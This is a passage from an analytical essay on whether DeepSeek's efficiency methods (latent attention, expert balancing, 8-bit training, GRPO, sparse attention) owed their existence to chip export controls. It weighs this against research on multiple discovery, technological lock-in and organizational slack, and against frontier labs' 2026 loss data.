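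Nvidia's training tools are better evidence than V4 that overlap is useful without a shortage, because Nvidia can use any chip it makes. V4 alone can't show this, since DeepSeek still wanted software that could tolerate slow links. Nvidia has added methods for overlapping communication and calculation to its tools, along with DeepEP, the communication software DeepSeek released after V3. It tested the tools by training V3's design on H100s and GB200s. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes a form of overlap that reduced expert traffic from 30% to 5% of all communication time on a different kind of AI chip.

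The reserved units look more like a stopgap. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers to build separate hardware for communication so that the main units could return to calculating. When serving users, DeepSeek already had the network cards do this work. DeepSeek complained about how Nvidia's chips connect the two kinds of link, and the H100 has the same design.

Somebody would probably have built something close to DualPipe within a year or two of V3 even if Nvidia had never made the H800. *Lancet* already overlapped communication with most of the available computation in April 2024, and large mixture-of-experts models were spreading across the industry. The later success of overlap is weaker evidence about its origin, because a method that exists only because of a shortage can still be useful on every chip.

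## DeepSeek methods that other laboratories were approaching too

Most of DeepSeek's best-known methods reduce requirements that every developer faces on any hardware, such as the memory needed for long texts, and have little to do with slow links between chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 17 innovations that went into V3's training and found that DeepSeek had developed five of them. This count may overstate DeepSeek's share, because developers tend to cite their own colleagues' work. To judge whether other laboratories would have developed DeepSeek's own methods anyway, we need to know how close they were to doing so.

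### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for telephone patents at almost the same time. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases and concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

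The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961) that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). On this view, discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation.

Two years later, Merton (1963) added a qualification in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He wrote that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. But historians usually know only who succeeded, and not how many others tried and failed, so nobody can say how many people it takes to make a solution likely within a given time. With too few, the discovery may not come in that period. This matters for DeepSeek because a shortage can change how many engineers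 work on a problem.

Two discoveries on such a list may also be less alike than they seem. A researcher who studies pairs of simultaneous papers wrote in INSEAD Knowledge that some pairs are more alike than others. Describing discoveries more loosely also makes more of them count as the same.

The discoverers may not have worked independently either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how ideas spread between AI laboratories when researchers gossip, change jobs or reconstruct a method from public information. Some shared influences, such as reading the same papers and facing the same bills, don't weaken the argument because they would have existed without the shortage too. But if one team knows that another has succeeded, its own success is only weak evidence that it would have found the method alone.

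Lists of multiple discoveries show that they happen, but not how often. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviewed attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once. Clancy estimated from the same survey that the risk of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017. The rate for US patents was only about 0.02%.

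If a scientist drops a project and each year there is a 2–3% chance that somebody else completes it, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54–67%. The First World War provides some support for this pessimistic estimate. When the war disrupted the exchange of journals, scientists on opposite sides drifted towards different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel.

These rates mostly describe ordinary research. Clancy concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. A way to make language models much cheaper is clearly such an idea, so a rate of 2–3% a year is probably far too low for DeepSeek's methods.

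### How many ideas everyone misses

Multiple discoveries can be common even if people miss many ideas. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared ideas to ripe apples and scientists to blindfolded pickers. If 1,000 people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, some will grab the same apple, and about 370 apples will stay on the tree. The psychologist Dean Simonton later developed chance models of this kind.

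The mathematics uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. If an idea has on average μ independent discoverers in some period, the chance that exactly n people find it is

P(n) = μⁿ × e^(−μ) / n!

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Nobody finds it | One person finds it | Two or more find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
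| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

When μ is 1, everyone misses 37% of ideas (e^(−1) ≈ 0.37), yet 42% of the ideas that people do find have more than one discoverer. A historian who looked only at successes could therefore conclude that discovery was inevitable. Kelly (2010) cites Simonton's study of Ogburn and Thomas's catalogue as evidence that inventors are nearly interchangeable. But even completely interchangeable inventors can miss ideas, as the pickers in Price's orchard miss apples.

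The model also gives the chance that somebody else would have found a given DeepSeek method. If μ counts only the other searchers, that chance is 1 − e^(−μ), which is 63% when μ is 1 and 95% when μ is 3. Nobody knows μ for any particular method, and it surely varies. It should be higher if the method would save everyone money and if several teams were already working on something similar.

### Latent attention and the memory for long texts

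In attention, each token draws on earlier ones. The model turns each token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To write the next token, it compares the latest token's query with all the earlier keys and averages the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match well. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. The earlier keys and values don't change, so the chip stores them in the KV cache.

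The chip has to read the whole cache from memory every time it writes a token. Shazeer (2019), in *Fast Transformer Decoding*, analysed this problem at Google. The ratio of memory access to arithmetic grows roughly in line with

n/d + 1/b

where n is the length of the text, d is the width of the model and b is the number of texts the chip handles at once. A chip may calculate a hundred times as fast as it reads memory, so unless this ratio is far below 1, the chip spends most of its time waiting. Handling more texts at once reduces 1/b but does nothing about n/d.

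Shazeer's solution, multi-query attention, makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, which divides n/d by the number of heads. A translation model with eight heads took 3.9 milliseconds to generate each step of its output, down from 47. Its score on a translation test fell only from 26.7 to 26.5. Training was hardly any faster, so almost all the benefit came when the model was in use. Google ran these tests on its own chips, almost three years before the export controls.

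Google then used multi-query attention in its large PaLM model. But Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) wrote in *GQA* that sharing a single set of keys and values could lower quality and make training unstable. Their compromise, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups, each with its own keys and values. They tested it by adapting an existing Google model with 5% of its original training compute. With ordinary attention, the model took 1.51 seconds per sample and scored 47.2 on average. With eight groups, it took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. Multi-query attention was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, but scored 46.6.

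DeepSeek's latent attention, which appeared in V2 in May 2024, stores a compressed summary for each token instead of the keys and values themselves. In V3 the summary has 512 numbers, from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values of all 128 heads. Another 64 numbers, shared by the heads, encode the token's position. The table applies the settings in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* to each kind of attention. The last column assumes two bytes per number and counts all 61 layers.

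| Kind of attention | Calculation | Numbers per token in each layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 × 128 × 128 | 32,768 | 512 GB |
| Grouped-query, eight groups | 2 × 8 × 128 | 2,048 | 32 GB |
| Latent | 512 + 64 | 576 | 9 GB |
| Multi-query | 2 × 1 × 128 | 256 | 4 GB |

Latent attention stores 57 times fewer numbers than ordinary attention would with V3's 128 heads. But a model of V3's width would conventionally have 56 heads, which would reduce the gap to a factor of 25. Latent attention's cache is 3.6 times smaller than that of grouped-query attention, the best alternative available in 2024. Multi-query attention has an even smaller cache than latent attention. DeepSeek's achievement was to get close to that size while, by its own account, matching the quality of ordinary attention.

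The chip restrictions did not make this problem worse on each chip, since DeepSeek's version of the H800 apparently read its memory as fast as an H100. A company with too few chips has an extra reason to serve more users on each one, but so does a company that wants to undercut its competitors, as DeepSeek did with V2.

Other researchers were trying to shrink the same cache in different ways. *MLKV* (2024), published a month after V2, proposed sharing keys and values between layers as well as between heads. But no other group is known to have been developing the kind of compression DeepSeek used.

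Other laboratories' response to latent attention also suggests that it was not an obvious next step. *TransMLA* (2025) argued for it and proposed a way to convert existing models, and the Chinese developer Moonshot used it in Kimi K2. Yet *HydraHead* (2026) still describes grouped-query attention, Google's method, as the predominant choice in language models. Most developers seem to have found Google's method good enough even with DeepSeek's design freely available, and they would have had even less reason to spend months inventing latent attention themselves. Somebody else would probably have matched its savings without losing quality, but perhaps not within a year.

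### Smaller experts and a better way to balance them

Google researchers were building mixture-of-experts models by 2017 and much larger ones by 2021. DeepSeek's version, published in January 2024, divides the network into more, smaller experts and adds a shared expert that every token uses.

Smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from for the same amount of calculation. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses two of them, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four gives the layer 64 experts, and a token can then use eight with the same amount of calculation, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations. Using smaller experts was a useful refinement, but it continued an established line of work, and any developer of such models could try different numbers and sizes of experts.

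A mixture-of-experts model works badly if its router keeps choosing the same few experts, because the others learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually dealt with this by adding an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use, to the loss minimised in training. If the penalty is too strong, the model gets worse at predicting text.

DeepSeek's alternative gives each expert an adjustable number, called a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overused experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts the router chooses, and the original scores still determine how much weight each chosen expert gets. DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", although V3 also uses a very small penalty to prevent extreme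 imbalance within a single text.

Anyone who trains a large mixture of experts faces this problem. Researchers had already tried other ways to avoid the penalty, including hash routing, a 2021 method that assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule. DeepSeek later used hash routing in the first few layers of V4. The bias method is also a simple feedback rule that needs no special hardware. But developers had relied on penalties for years before DeepSeek published the bias method, so somebody else might not have found it within a year.

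### Training with 8-bit numbers

Computers can store a number in fewer bits with some loss of accuracy. V3 used 8-bit numbers for most of its matrix multiplication, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit format also reduces the memory needed for intermediate results and the amount of data the chips send to the experts.

The main difficulty is that an 8-bit format has only 256 possible codes. The software scales each list of numbers to fit the format's range, so one unusually large number can make many small ones round to zero. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. The groups were 128 numbers for the intermediate results and blocks of 128 by 128 for the model's parameters.

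Small errors also built up when the chip added many products together, because the H800's fast arithmetic units kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In one of DeepSeek's tests, the errors reached nearly 2%. The engineers moved the total to more accurate units after every 128 additions. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the 8-bit version's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

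DeepSeek said it was the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model, but it cited earlier 8-bit training research from 2022, 2023 and 2024. There is also good evidence that chip makers were moving the same way. Nvidia's H100 already had hardware for 8-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips, Blackwell, would support scaling in small groups, which DeepSeek described as highly consistent with its own approach. Since chips take years to design, Nvidia must have started on this well before V3.

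DeepSeek attributed the limited accuracy of the running total to Nvidia's Hopper design, which the H800 and the H100 share, so the export controls didn't cause this problem either. A laboratory with plenty of H100s would have run into it too, and could have doubled its arithmetic speed by solving it. DeepSeek probably brought 8-bit training of very large models forward by months.

### Predicting more than one token

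In training, V3 learned to predict both the next token and the one after it, which gave it more to learn from each piece of text. When V3 generates text, the part that predicts the second token can also draft it ahead of time for the main model to check, which can be faster than producing every token separately.

DeepSeek said Meta's 2024 work had inspired its use of multi-token prediction. Meta's version predicts several future tokens in parallel, using separate output units, while DeepSeek's predicts them in order so that each prediction can draw on the one before. Another 2024 system, EAGLE, had already used a similar sequence of predictions to speed up text generation.

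Scarcity can hardly have been essential here, since Meta had one of the world's largest computing budgets and had already published the main idea. DeepSeek kept its version unchanged in V4 but has since partly moved away from it. It left the method out of the main training for V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, and used a separately trained component for drafting (DeepSeek, 2026).

### GRPO, R1-Zero and the race to follow o1

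Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell whether an answer was better or worse than expected. With PPO, which OpenAI published in 2017, developers usually train a second model to estimate how well the first will do. This second model can be as large as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek's GRPO, which it introduced in a 2024 paper on mathematics, does without the second model. The model being trained answers the same question several times, and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average:

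advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model gives four answers to a question, and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the correct one more likely. If all four are correct, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

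Epoch AI names GRPO and latent attention as innovations that show DeepSeek's good research taste. GRPO's central step, subtracting an average reward, was already common in reinforcement learning. As language models grew, using a second model in training took more compute, so every laboratory had a reason to look for a simpler method.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by using GRPO to reward a base model for correct answers, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. OpenAI had announced o1 four months before R1 came out. It said it had used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length, but not exactly how. Moonshot released a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot rewarded correct final answers and used no second model to estimate progress, although its training algorithm was different.

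Neither R1 nor k1.5 was independent of o1, although they look like a clear case of simultaneous discovery. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, other laboratories knew it was worth the effort. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile and notes that several laboratories followed o1 within months. It also cites a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information.

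Kimi k1.5 is good evidence that this kind of reasoning model did not depend on DeepSeek. It is much weaker evidence that the model did not depend on the compute shortage, because Moonshot was under the same export controls. OpenAI's o1 is better evidence of that, since OpenAI had far more compute and developed such a model first. DeepSeek may still have found a simpler method than OpenAI's, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two.

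### Sparse attention and Muon in V4

By 2026 developers wanted models to work through very long documents and carry out tasks with many steps. Even a compressed cache becomes large when a text has a million tokens, and comparing each new token with all the earlier ones takes a great deal of arithmetic. V4's compressed sparse attention reduces both costs:

1. The model merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one.
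2. A small scoring component compares the new token with these merged entries and picks the most relevant ones.
3. The attention heads read only those entries, along with uncompressed entries for the most recent tokens.

V4 alternates these layers with others that merge many more tokens into each entry and read all the merged entries. In both kinds of layer, the heads share one set of keys and values, as in Shazeer's 2019 method.

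DeepSeek estimated that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% of the operations and 7% of the cache. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% as large as that of a common design, grouped-query attention with eight groups. V3's latent attention would need 28% as much cache per layer as that design, so V4-Pro made a larger proportional cut than the earlier step from grouped-query to latent attention.

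These figures apply to extremely long texts, where attention accounts for most of the computation, so the savings on a short question would be much smaller. The savings also come partly from lower numerical precision, in addition to the new attention. V4 stores most of the cache in 8 bits, which cuts its size by nearly half compared with 16 bits, and uses 4-bit arithmetic to score the entries.

Researchers had thought of the basic ideas long before DeepSeek used them. In 2019 Shazeer listed two other ways to reduce memory traffic, looking only at nearby tokens or compressing the earlier positions, and cited work on compression from 2018. Google's Gemini models could also handle a million tokens before V4. Google has published little about how it made this practical, so it may have used a similar method, a different one, or just more chips.

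DeepSeek replaced V4's combination of layers within months. V4.1-Flash shares cache entries between layers and stores them in 4 bits, which reduces the main cache to 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. YOCO, a 2024 design from outside the company, inspired a related change that lets the upper half of the model build its cache from the output of the lower half. Teams have evidently kept improving on one another's ways of shrinking the cache, which makes it less likely that progress would have stopped if any one of them had been missing.

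For V4, DeepSeek also adopted Muon, an optimizer developed elsewhere. An optimizer is the part of the training software that determines how to change the model's parameters. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters and evens out the size of the change in different directions, so that a few strong directions don't dominate. DeepSeek found that Muon made learning faster and training more stable. It credited the method to a 2024 publication by Jordan and colleagues and a 2025 one by Liu and colleagues, and changed some details of the calculation. DeepSeek's shortage cannot have been essential to Muon's invention, though it may have given the company a stronger reason to adopt it.

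### What a precursor can prove

A precursor contains part of an idea, but the next step may still take a long time. Multi-query attention appeared in November 2019 and grouped-query attention in May 2023. The later method only required choosing a number of groups between one and the number of heads, which looks obvious in hindsight. It still took three and a half years, even though Google had published a description of the problem and had plenty of engineers.

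Ainslie and colleagues and Markus Rabe then developed grouped-query attention at about the same time. Ainslie and colleagues acknowledged that Rabe had done so independently, though his code was in the same Google software library that they used for their experiments, so the two efforts had a good deal in common. The knowledge had existed for years, but large language models had become popular by 2023, and the timing was probably due to more people urgently needing to serve them cheaply.

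Precursors are also easy to find when one starts from a successful method and searches backwards. The same kind of search would turn up early versions of many ideas that nobody completed. Precursors are better evidence that other laboratories were approaching a method when several groups were working on the same problem just before it appeared, or when a company had already committed money to a similar solution, as Nvidia had with small-group scaling.

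The verdicts in the table are judgements about how soon someone other than DeepSeek would have published a method that saved about as much. "Likely anyway" means that others already had such a method or would have published one within about a year, and "likely later" means within about three years. This test is stricter than asking what would have happened without the shortage, because DeepSeek's engineers would still have been at work in that case. "Likely later" therefore doesn't mean that the shortage was essential.

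| Method | Cost it addresses | Nearest precursor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent attention | Memory for the KV cache | Grouped-query attention (Google, 2023) | Likely later |
| Smaller and shared experts | Calculation per token | Google's mixtures of experts (2017–2021) | Likely anyway |
| Balancing with a bias | Idle chips and lost quality | Auxiliary losses; hash routing (2021) | Likely later |
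| 8-bit training | Arithmetic and memory in training | Earlier 8-bit research; small-group scaling in Nvidia's chips | Likely anyway |
| Multi-token prediction | Training data and slow writing | Meta's version (2024) | Likely anyway |
| GRPO | A second model in reinforcement learning | PPO (OpenAI, 2017) | Likely anyway |
| R1-Zero's training | Worked examples of reasoning | o1 (OpenAI, 2024) | Likely anyway |
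| Compressed sparse attention | Memory and arithmetic for very long texts | Compression of earlier positions (2018) | Unclear |
| Muon | Compute needed for training | Jordan and colleagues (2024) | Likely anyway |

The table relies on published work. If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic was using something like latent attention or the bias method before DeepSeek described it, the verdict should be "likely anyway", at least for that laboratory. But an unpublished method does not help anyone else, so smaller developers would still have had to wait for somebody to publish one.

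## Whether abundant compute entrenches existing methods

Brookings argued that abundance leaves American laboratories with less reason to be efficient. A fuller version of this argument has three premises:

1. A laboratory with ample compute finds it safest to enlarge a method it already knows.
2. Money, hardware and careers then gather around that method.
3. Researchers therefore leave alternatives untested and neglect efficiency.

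The first premise can be true even if the third is false, because a rich laboratory can both train larger models and pay people to look for new methods.

### Why enlarging a known method looks safe

Developers can forecast what they will gain from a larger model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a model's loss falls as compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They found that, roughly,

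loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts loss by about 11%, so a manager who wants a larger cluster can promise a specific improvement, which nobody can do for an untried design.

Epoch AI adds that a failed gamble costs more in a larger training run. Frontier laboratories may therefore keep to recipes they trust, while poorer ones try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. But the size of the run also raises the reward for success. Suppose a run costs M and an untried method has a chance q of working. If it works, the laboratory gains g × M, and if it fails, the laboratory loses M. The expected gain is

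M × [qg − (1 − q)]

With q = 0.2 and g = 5, the gamble is worth $1 million on a $5 million run and $100 million on a $500 million run. A laboratory that cared only about the average result would take it at either size.

Rich laboratories may still be more cautious, because a $500 million failure can end careers and leave a company months behind its rivals. But small laboratories also have reason to be cautious. DeepSeek had too few chips to risk many failed runs as long as V3's, while a developer with ten times as many could have tried the same run on a tenth of them.

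Rich laboratories made an expensive mistake by following the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues, who had advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models instead of more text. DeepMind's Gopher, published in 2021, had 280 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind concluded from more than 400 training runs that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. Their Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much training compute as Gopher, beat it on most tests and needed about a quarter of the computation to run.

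For about two years, some of the richest developers applied a poor recipe to ever larger models, which largely fits the argument. But the laboratory that found the error was also rich, and it found the error by using compute to run hundreds of smaller experiments.

### Lock-in, the hardware lottery and narrowing

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur explained how an early lead can entrench a technology. In his simplest example, technologies A and B both improve as more people adopt them, but B improves faster.

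| Earlier adoptions | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first user picks A, which makes A slightly better, so the second user picks A too. After 100 adoptions, A has a payoff of 20 for each user, and nobody has discovered that B would have had a payoff of 34 if users had adopted it instead.

If people switched to B at that point, they would do worse than with A for about the next 80 adoptions and lose about 640 units of value in total. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, objected that lock-in is wasteful only if switching would gain more value than it loses, and that the owner of a much better technology can profit by subsidising its first users.

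A laboratory with plenty of compute can keep developing a new method through bad early results more easily than one with little, so abundance could help a field escape lock-in to existing methods. But rivals can copy a published method once another laboratory has paid to improve it, which may weaken the incentive to fund that work.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, applied a similar idea to AI in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks, the family that includes today's language models. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to them. Neural networks became the dominant approach only after 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics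 chips designed for video games.

More computing power of the right kind ended that lock-in, so the example fits poorly with the claim that abundant compute entrenches existing methods. Hooker worried that hardware had since become specialised again. *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by the Google engineers Barham and Isard, reports that capsule networks, a proposed alternative for recognising images, ran poorly because chip makers and programmers had tuned hardware and software for the usual operations.

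*The Grand Illusion* (2023), which Hooker later wrote with Fraser Mince and others, tested whether common AI software could move between types of chip. Some packages lost more than 40% of their key functions in the move, and some functions that still worked became far too slow. An unusual idea is therefore harder to try, even for somebody with plenty of chips.

DeepSeek was still subject to this lottery under the chip restrictions, because Nvidia built the H800, like the H100, for large matrix multiplications. The restrictions gave DeepSeek's engineers more reason to use their chips efficiently, but didn't make the chips any better suited to quite different methods.

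*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) analysed the topics of AI preprints and found that their variety had stopped growing in the preceding years. Research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and had more influence on later work. Company researchers also specialised more in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

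These findings support the second premise, but they don't isolate the effect of compute. Deep learning was producing better results than its rivals, so researchers with modest budgets had good reason to adopt it too. Companies also choose research subjects for their commercial value. Showing that the narrowing was a mistake would require evidence that a neglected approach would have done better.

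High pay also draws people towards the same methods. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Rich laboratories will therefore attract many of the best researchers to whatever they decide to work on.

### How much slack helps innovation

Management researchers use the word slack for resources beyond the minimum an organisation needs for its current output. Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, tested its effects with data from 264 departments of two multinational companies. They asked managers how badly a department's work would suffer if it lost 10% of its staff time or 10% of its budget. They took a very small expected effect to mean that the department had a lot of slack.

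Nohria and Gulati (1997), in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?*, found that departments with a moderate amount of slack innovated most. They explained that too little slack discourages experiments with uncertain results, while too much leads to complacency and weak controls.

An invented formula makes the shape easier to see. Let slack s run from 0 to 1. Suppose the number of experiments is proportional to s and the share that managers choose well is 1 − s. Successful innovations are then proportional to

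s × (1 − s)

Cutting slack by 0.2 raises the result from 0.16 to 0.24 when slack starts at 0.8, but lowers it from 0.24 to 0.16 when slack starts at 0.4. A shortage of the same size can thus help a laboratory with more slack and harm one with less.

Later research partly supports this. In *The relationship between organizational slack and innovation*, Terry Mousa and Chowdhury (2014) found a similar pattern between financial slack and research spending at American public companies from 1993 to 2011, including during downturns, though spending is only an input to innovation. *A reexamination of the organizational slack and innovation relationship* (2015) found the most innovation where slack was moderately high and the least where it was low or moderately low. Some other researchers have found that slack only helps innovation, while others have found that it only hurts.

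The 1996 data came from only two companies, and managers judged their own slack. None of their departments faced costs close to those of a large training run. Still, the results are some evidence that abundance can make people complacent, and at least as much evidence that a severe shortage discourages experiments.

Slack also depends on how much an organisation is trying to do. A small laboratory with idle chips has more slack than one that has committed all of its 100,000 chips for months ahead. We therefore can't tell from chip counts which side of the peak OpenAI or DeepSeek was on.

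### Sutton's bitter lesson

A laboratory that keeps enlarging a known method may be right to do so. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Chess programs built on deep search beat those built on human understanding of the game, and much the same happened in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each case, researchers had added human knowledge to their programs, which helped at first but hindered progress as computing became cheaper.

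Sutton thought researchers made this mistake because they worked as if the amount of compute would never change. If compute is fixed, using human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. Scarcity might encourage clever methods that stop being useful once compute is plentiful. DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token looks like a small example, since the company dropped it in V4. Latent attention seems likely to stay useful, because it saves memory in models of any size.

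Somebody can accept the bitter lesson and still think that the industry has settled on the wrong approach, because the lesson is a case for methods that keep improving with more compute, not for any particular one of them. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that language models were the wrong basis for general intelligence because they learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience.

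### What compute-rich laboratories have invented

Epoch AI points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. If abundant compute stopped people looking for new methods, the main ones should have come from organizations with less of it. Epoch AI also concedes that these inventions may not have needed much compute.

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, supports that concession. In 2017, Google researchers trained the larger of their two original translation models in three and a half days on eight GPUs, which many universities could have afforded. But the case still counts against the complacency argument, because efficiency was part of the purpose even at one of the richest laboratories. Earlier networks read a sentence one word at a time, which left much of a chip idle, while the transformer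 processes all the words at once. It produced better translations than the best earlier systems with a small fraction of the training compute.

Reasoning models allow a closer comparison because OpenAI tried a new method and a larger model at about the same time. It trained o1 and o3 with large amounts of reinforcement learning, and it built GPT-4.5, a larger model of the older kind. The table uses figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of data published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Loss measures prediction error before reinforcement learning, and the capability score is Anthropic's index of results on many tests.

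| Model | Loss on OpenAI's own code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o. o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22, with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also needs compute, but OpenAI had clearly not put all its effort into making the old kind of model bigger.

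Abundant compute did not prevent the development of reasoning models, the most important change of method since the first large language models. The change also sped up later progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a one-off jump with reasoning models, followed by a trend about two to three times as fast as that of other models.

### Efficiency at the frontier in 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released unusually detailed records of their models' losses. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures. Kaplan (2026) explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this kind of loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it leaves out much of what makes recent models capable.

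Anthropic had billions of dollars to spend on chips and was evidently still working hard on efficiency. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capability in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which is still up to 30 times as many as V3 used. Our World in Data puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26, more than nine times that limit. The loss of Anthropic's models, measured on its own test text, fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 in late 2026.

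A laboratory's estimate of algorithmic progress depends partly on the scale at which it tests new methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. If the company tried the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the old ones might need 2.5 × 10^25 to match the result. The gain would then be only 2.5 times, because some methods work better in larger runs. Kaplan's conclusion could still hold after this correction, but part of what a laboratory calls algorithmic progress may exist only because its compute grew.

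OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, used data on 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR put the acceleration at between four and ten times, and measures of capability did not speed up as much.

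*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reasoning and other training done after pretraining, the first stage. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, offers a simpler explanation than complacency: OpenAI tried to scale up pretraining for two years and failed, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. If that is right, OpenAI was not complacent, though it may have been slow to try anything else.

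Compute might explain much of the later fall. Epoch AI's rough guess is that training GPT-4o took 4 × 10^25 operations, so GPT-6 Astra would have used about 23 times as many. If the 2020 scaling law applied, that increase alone would reduce loss from 0.904 to about 0.77. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version, reached 0.761. The calculation is crude, because the scaling law was fitted to different text and the compute estimate for GPT-6 Astra may include reinforcement learning. Still, it means OpenAI's falling loss is much weaker evidence of better algorithms than Anthropic's combination of falling loss and fairly small training runs.

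### Whether rich laboratories are short of compute too

A defender of the scarcity thesis can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic never have enough compute either. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and laboratories use most of the compute they buy for experiments. So scarcity may have driven their efficiency work too.

This reply is useful if it leads to a testable prediction. For example, the prediction might be that a laboratory puts more effort into saving compute when it has fewer chips than it planned for, and less after a new data centre opens. Researchers with access to the laboratory's records could check how staff divided their time before and after. They could also ask Nohria and Gulati's question about a 10% cut. If the amount of efficiency work stayed the same no matter how scarce compute became, this version of the thesis would be wrong.

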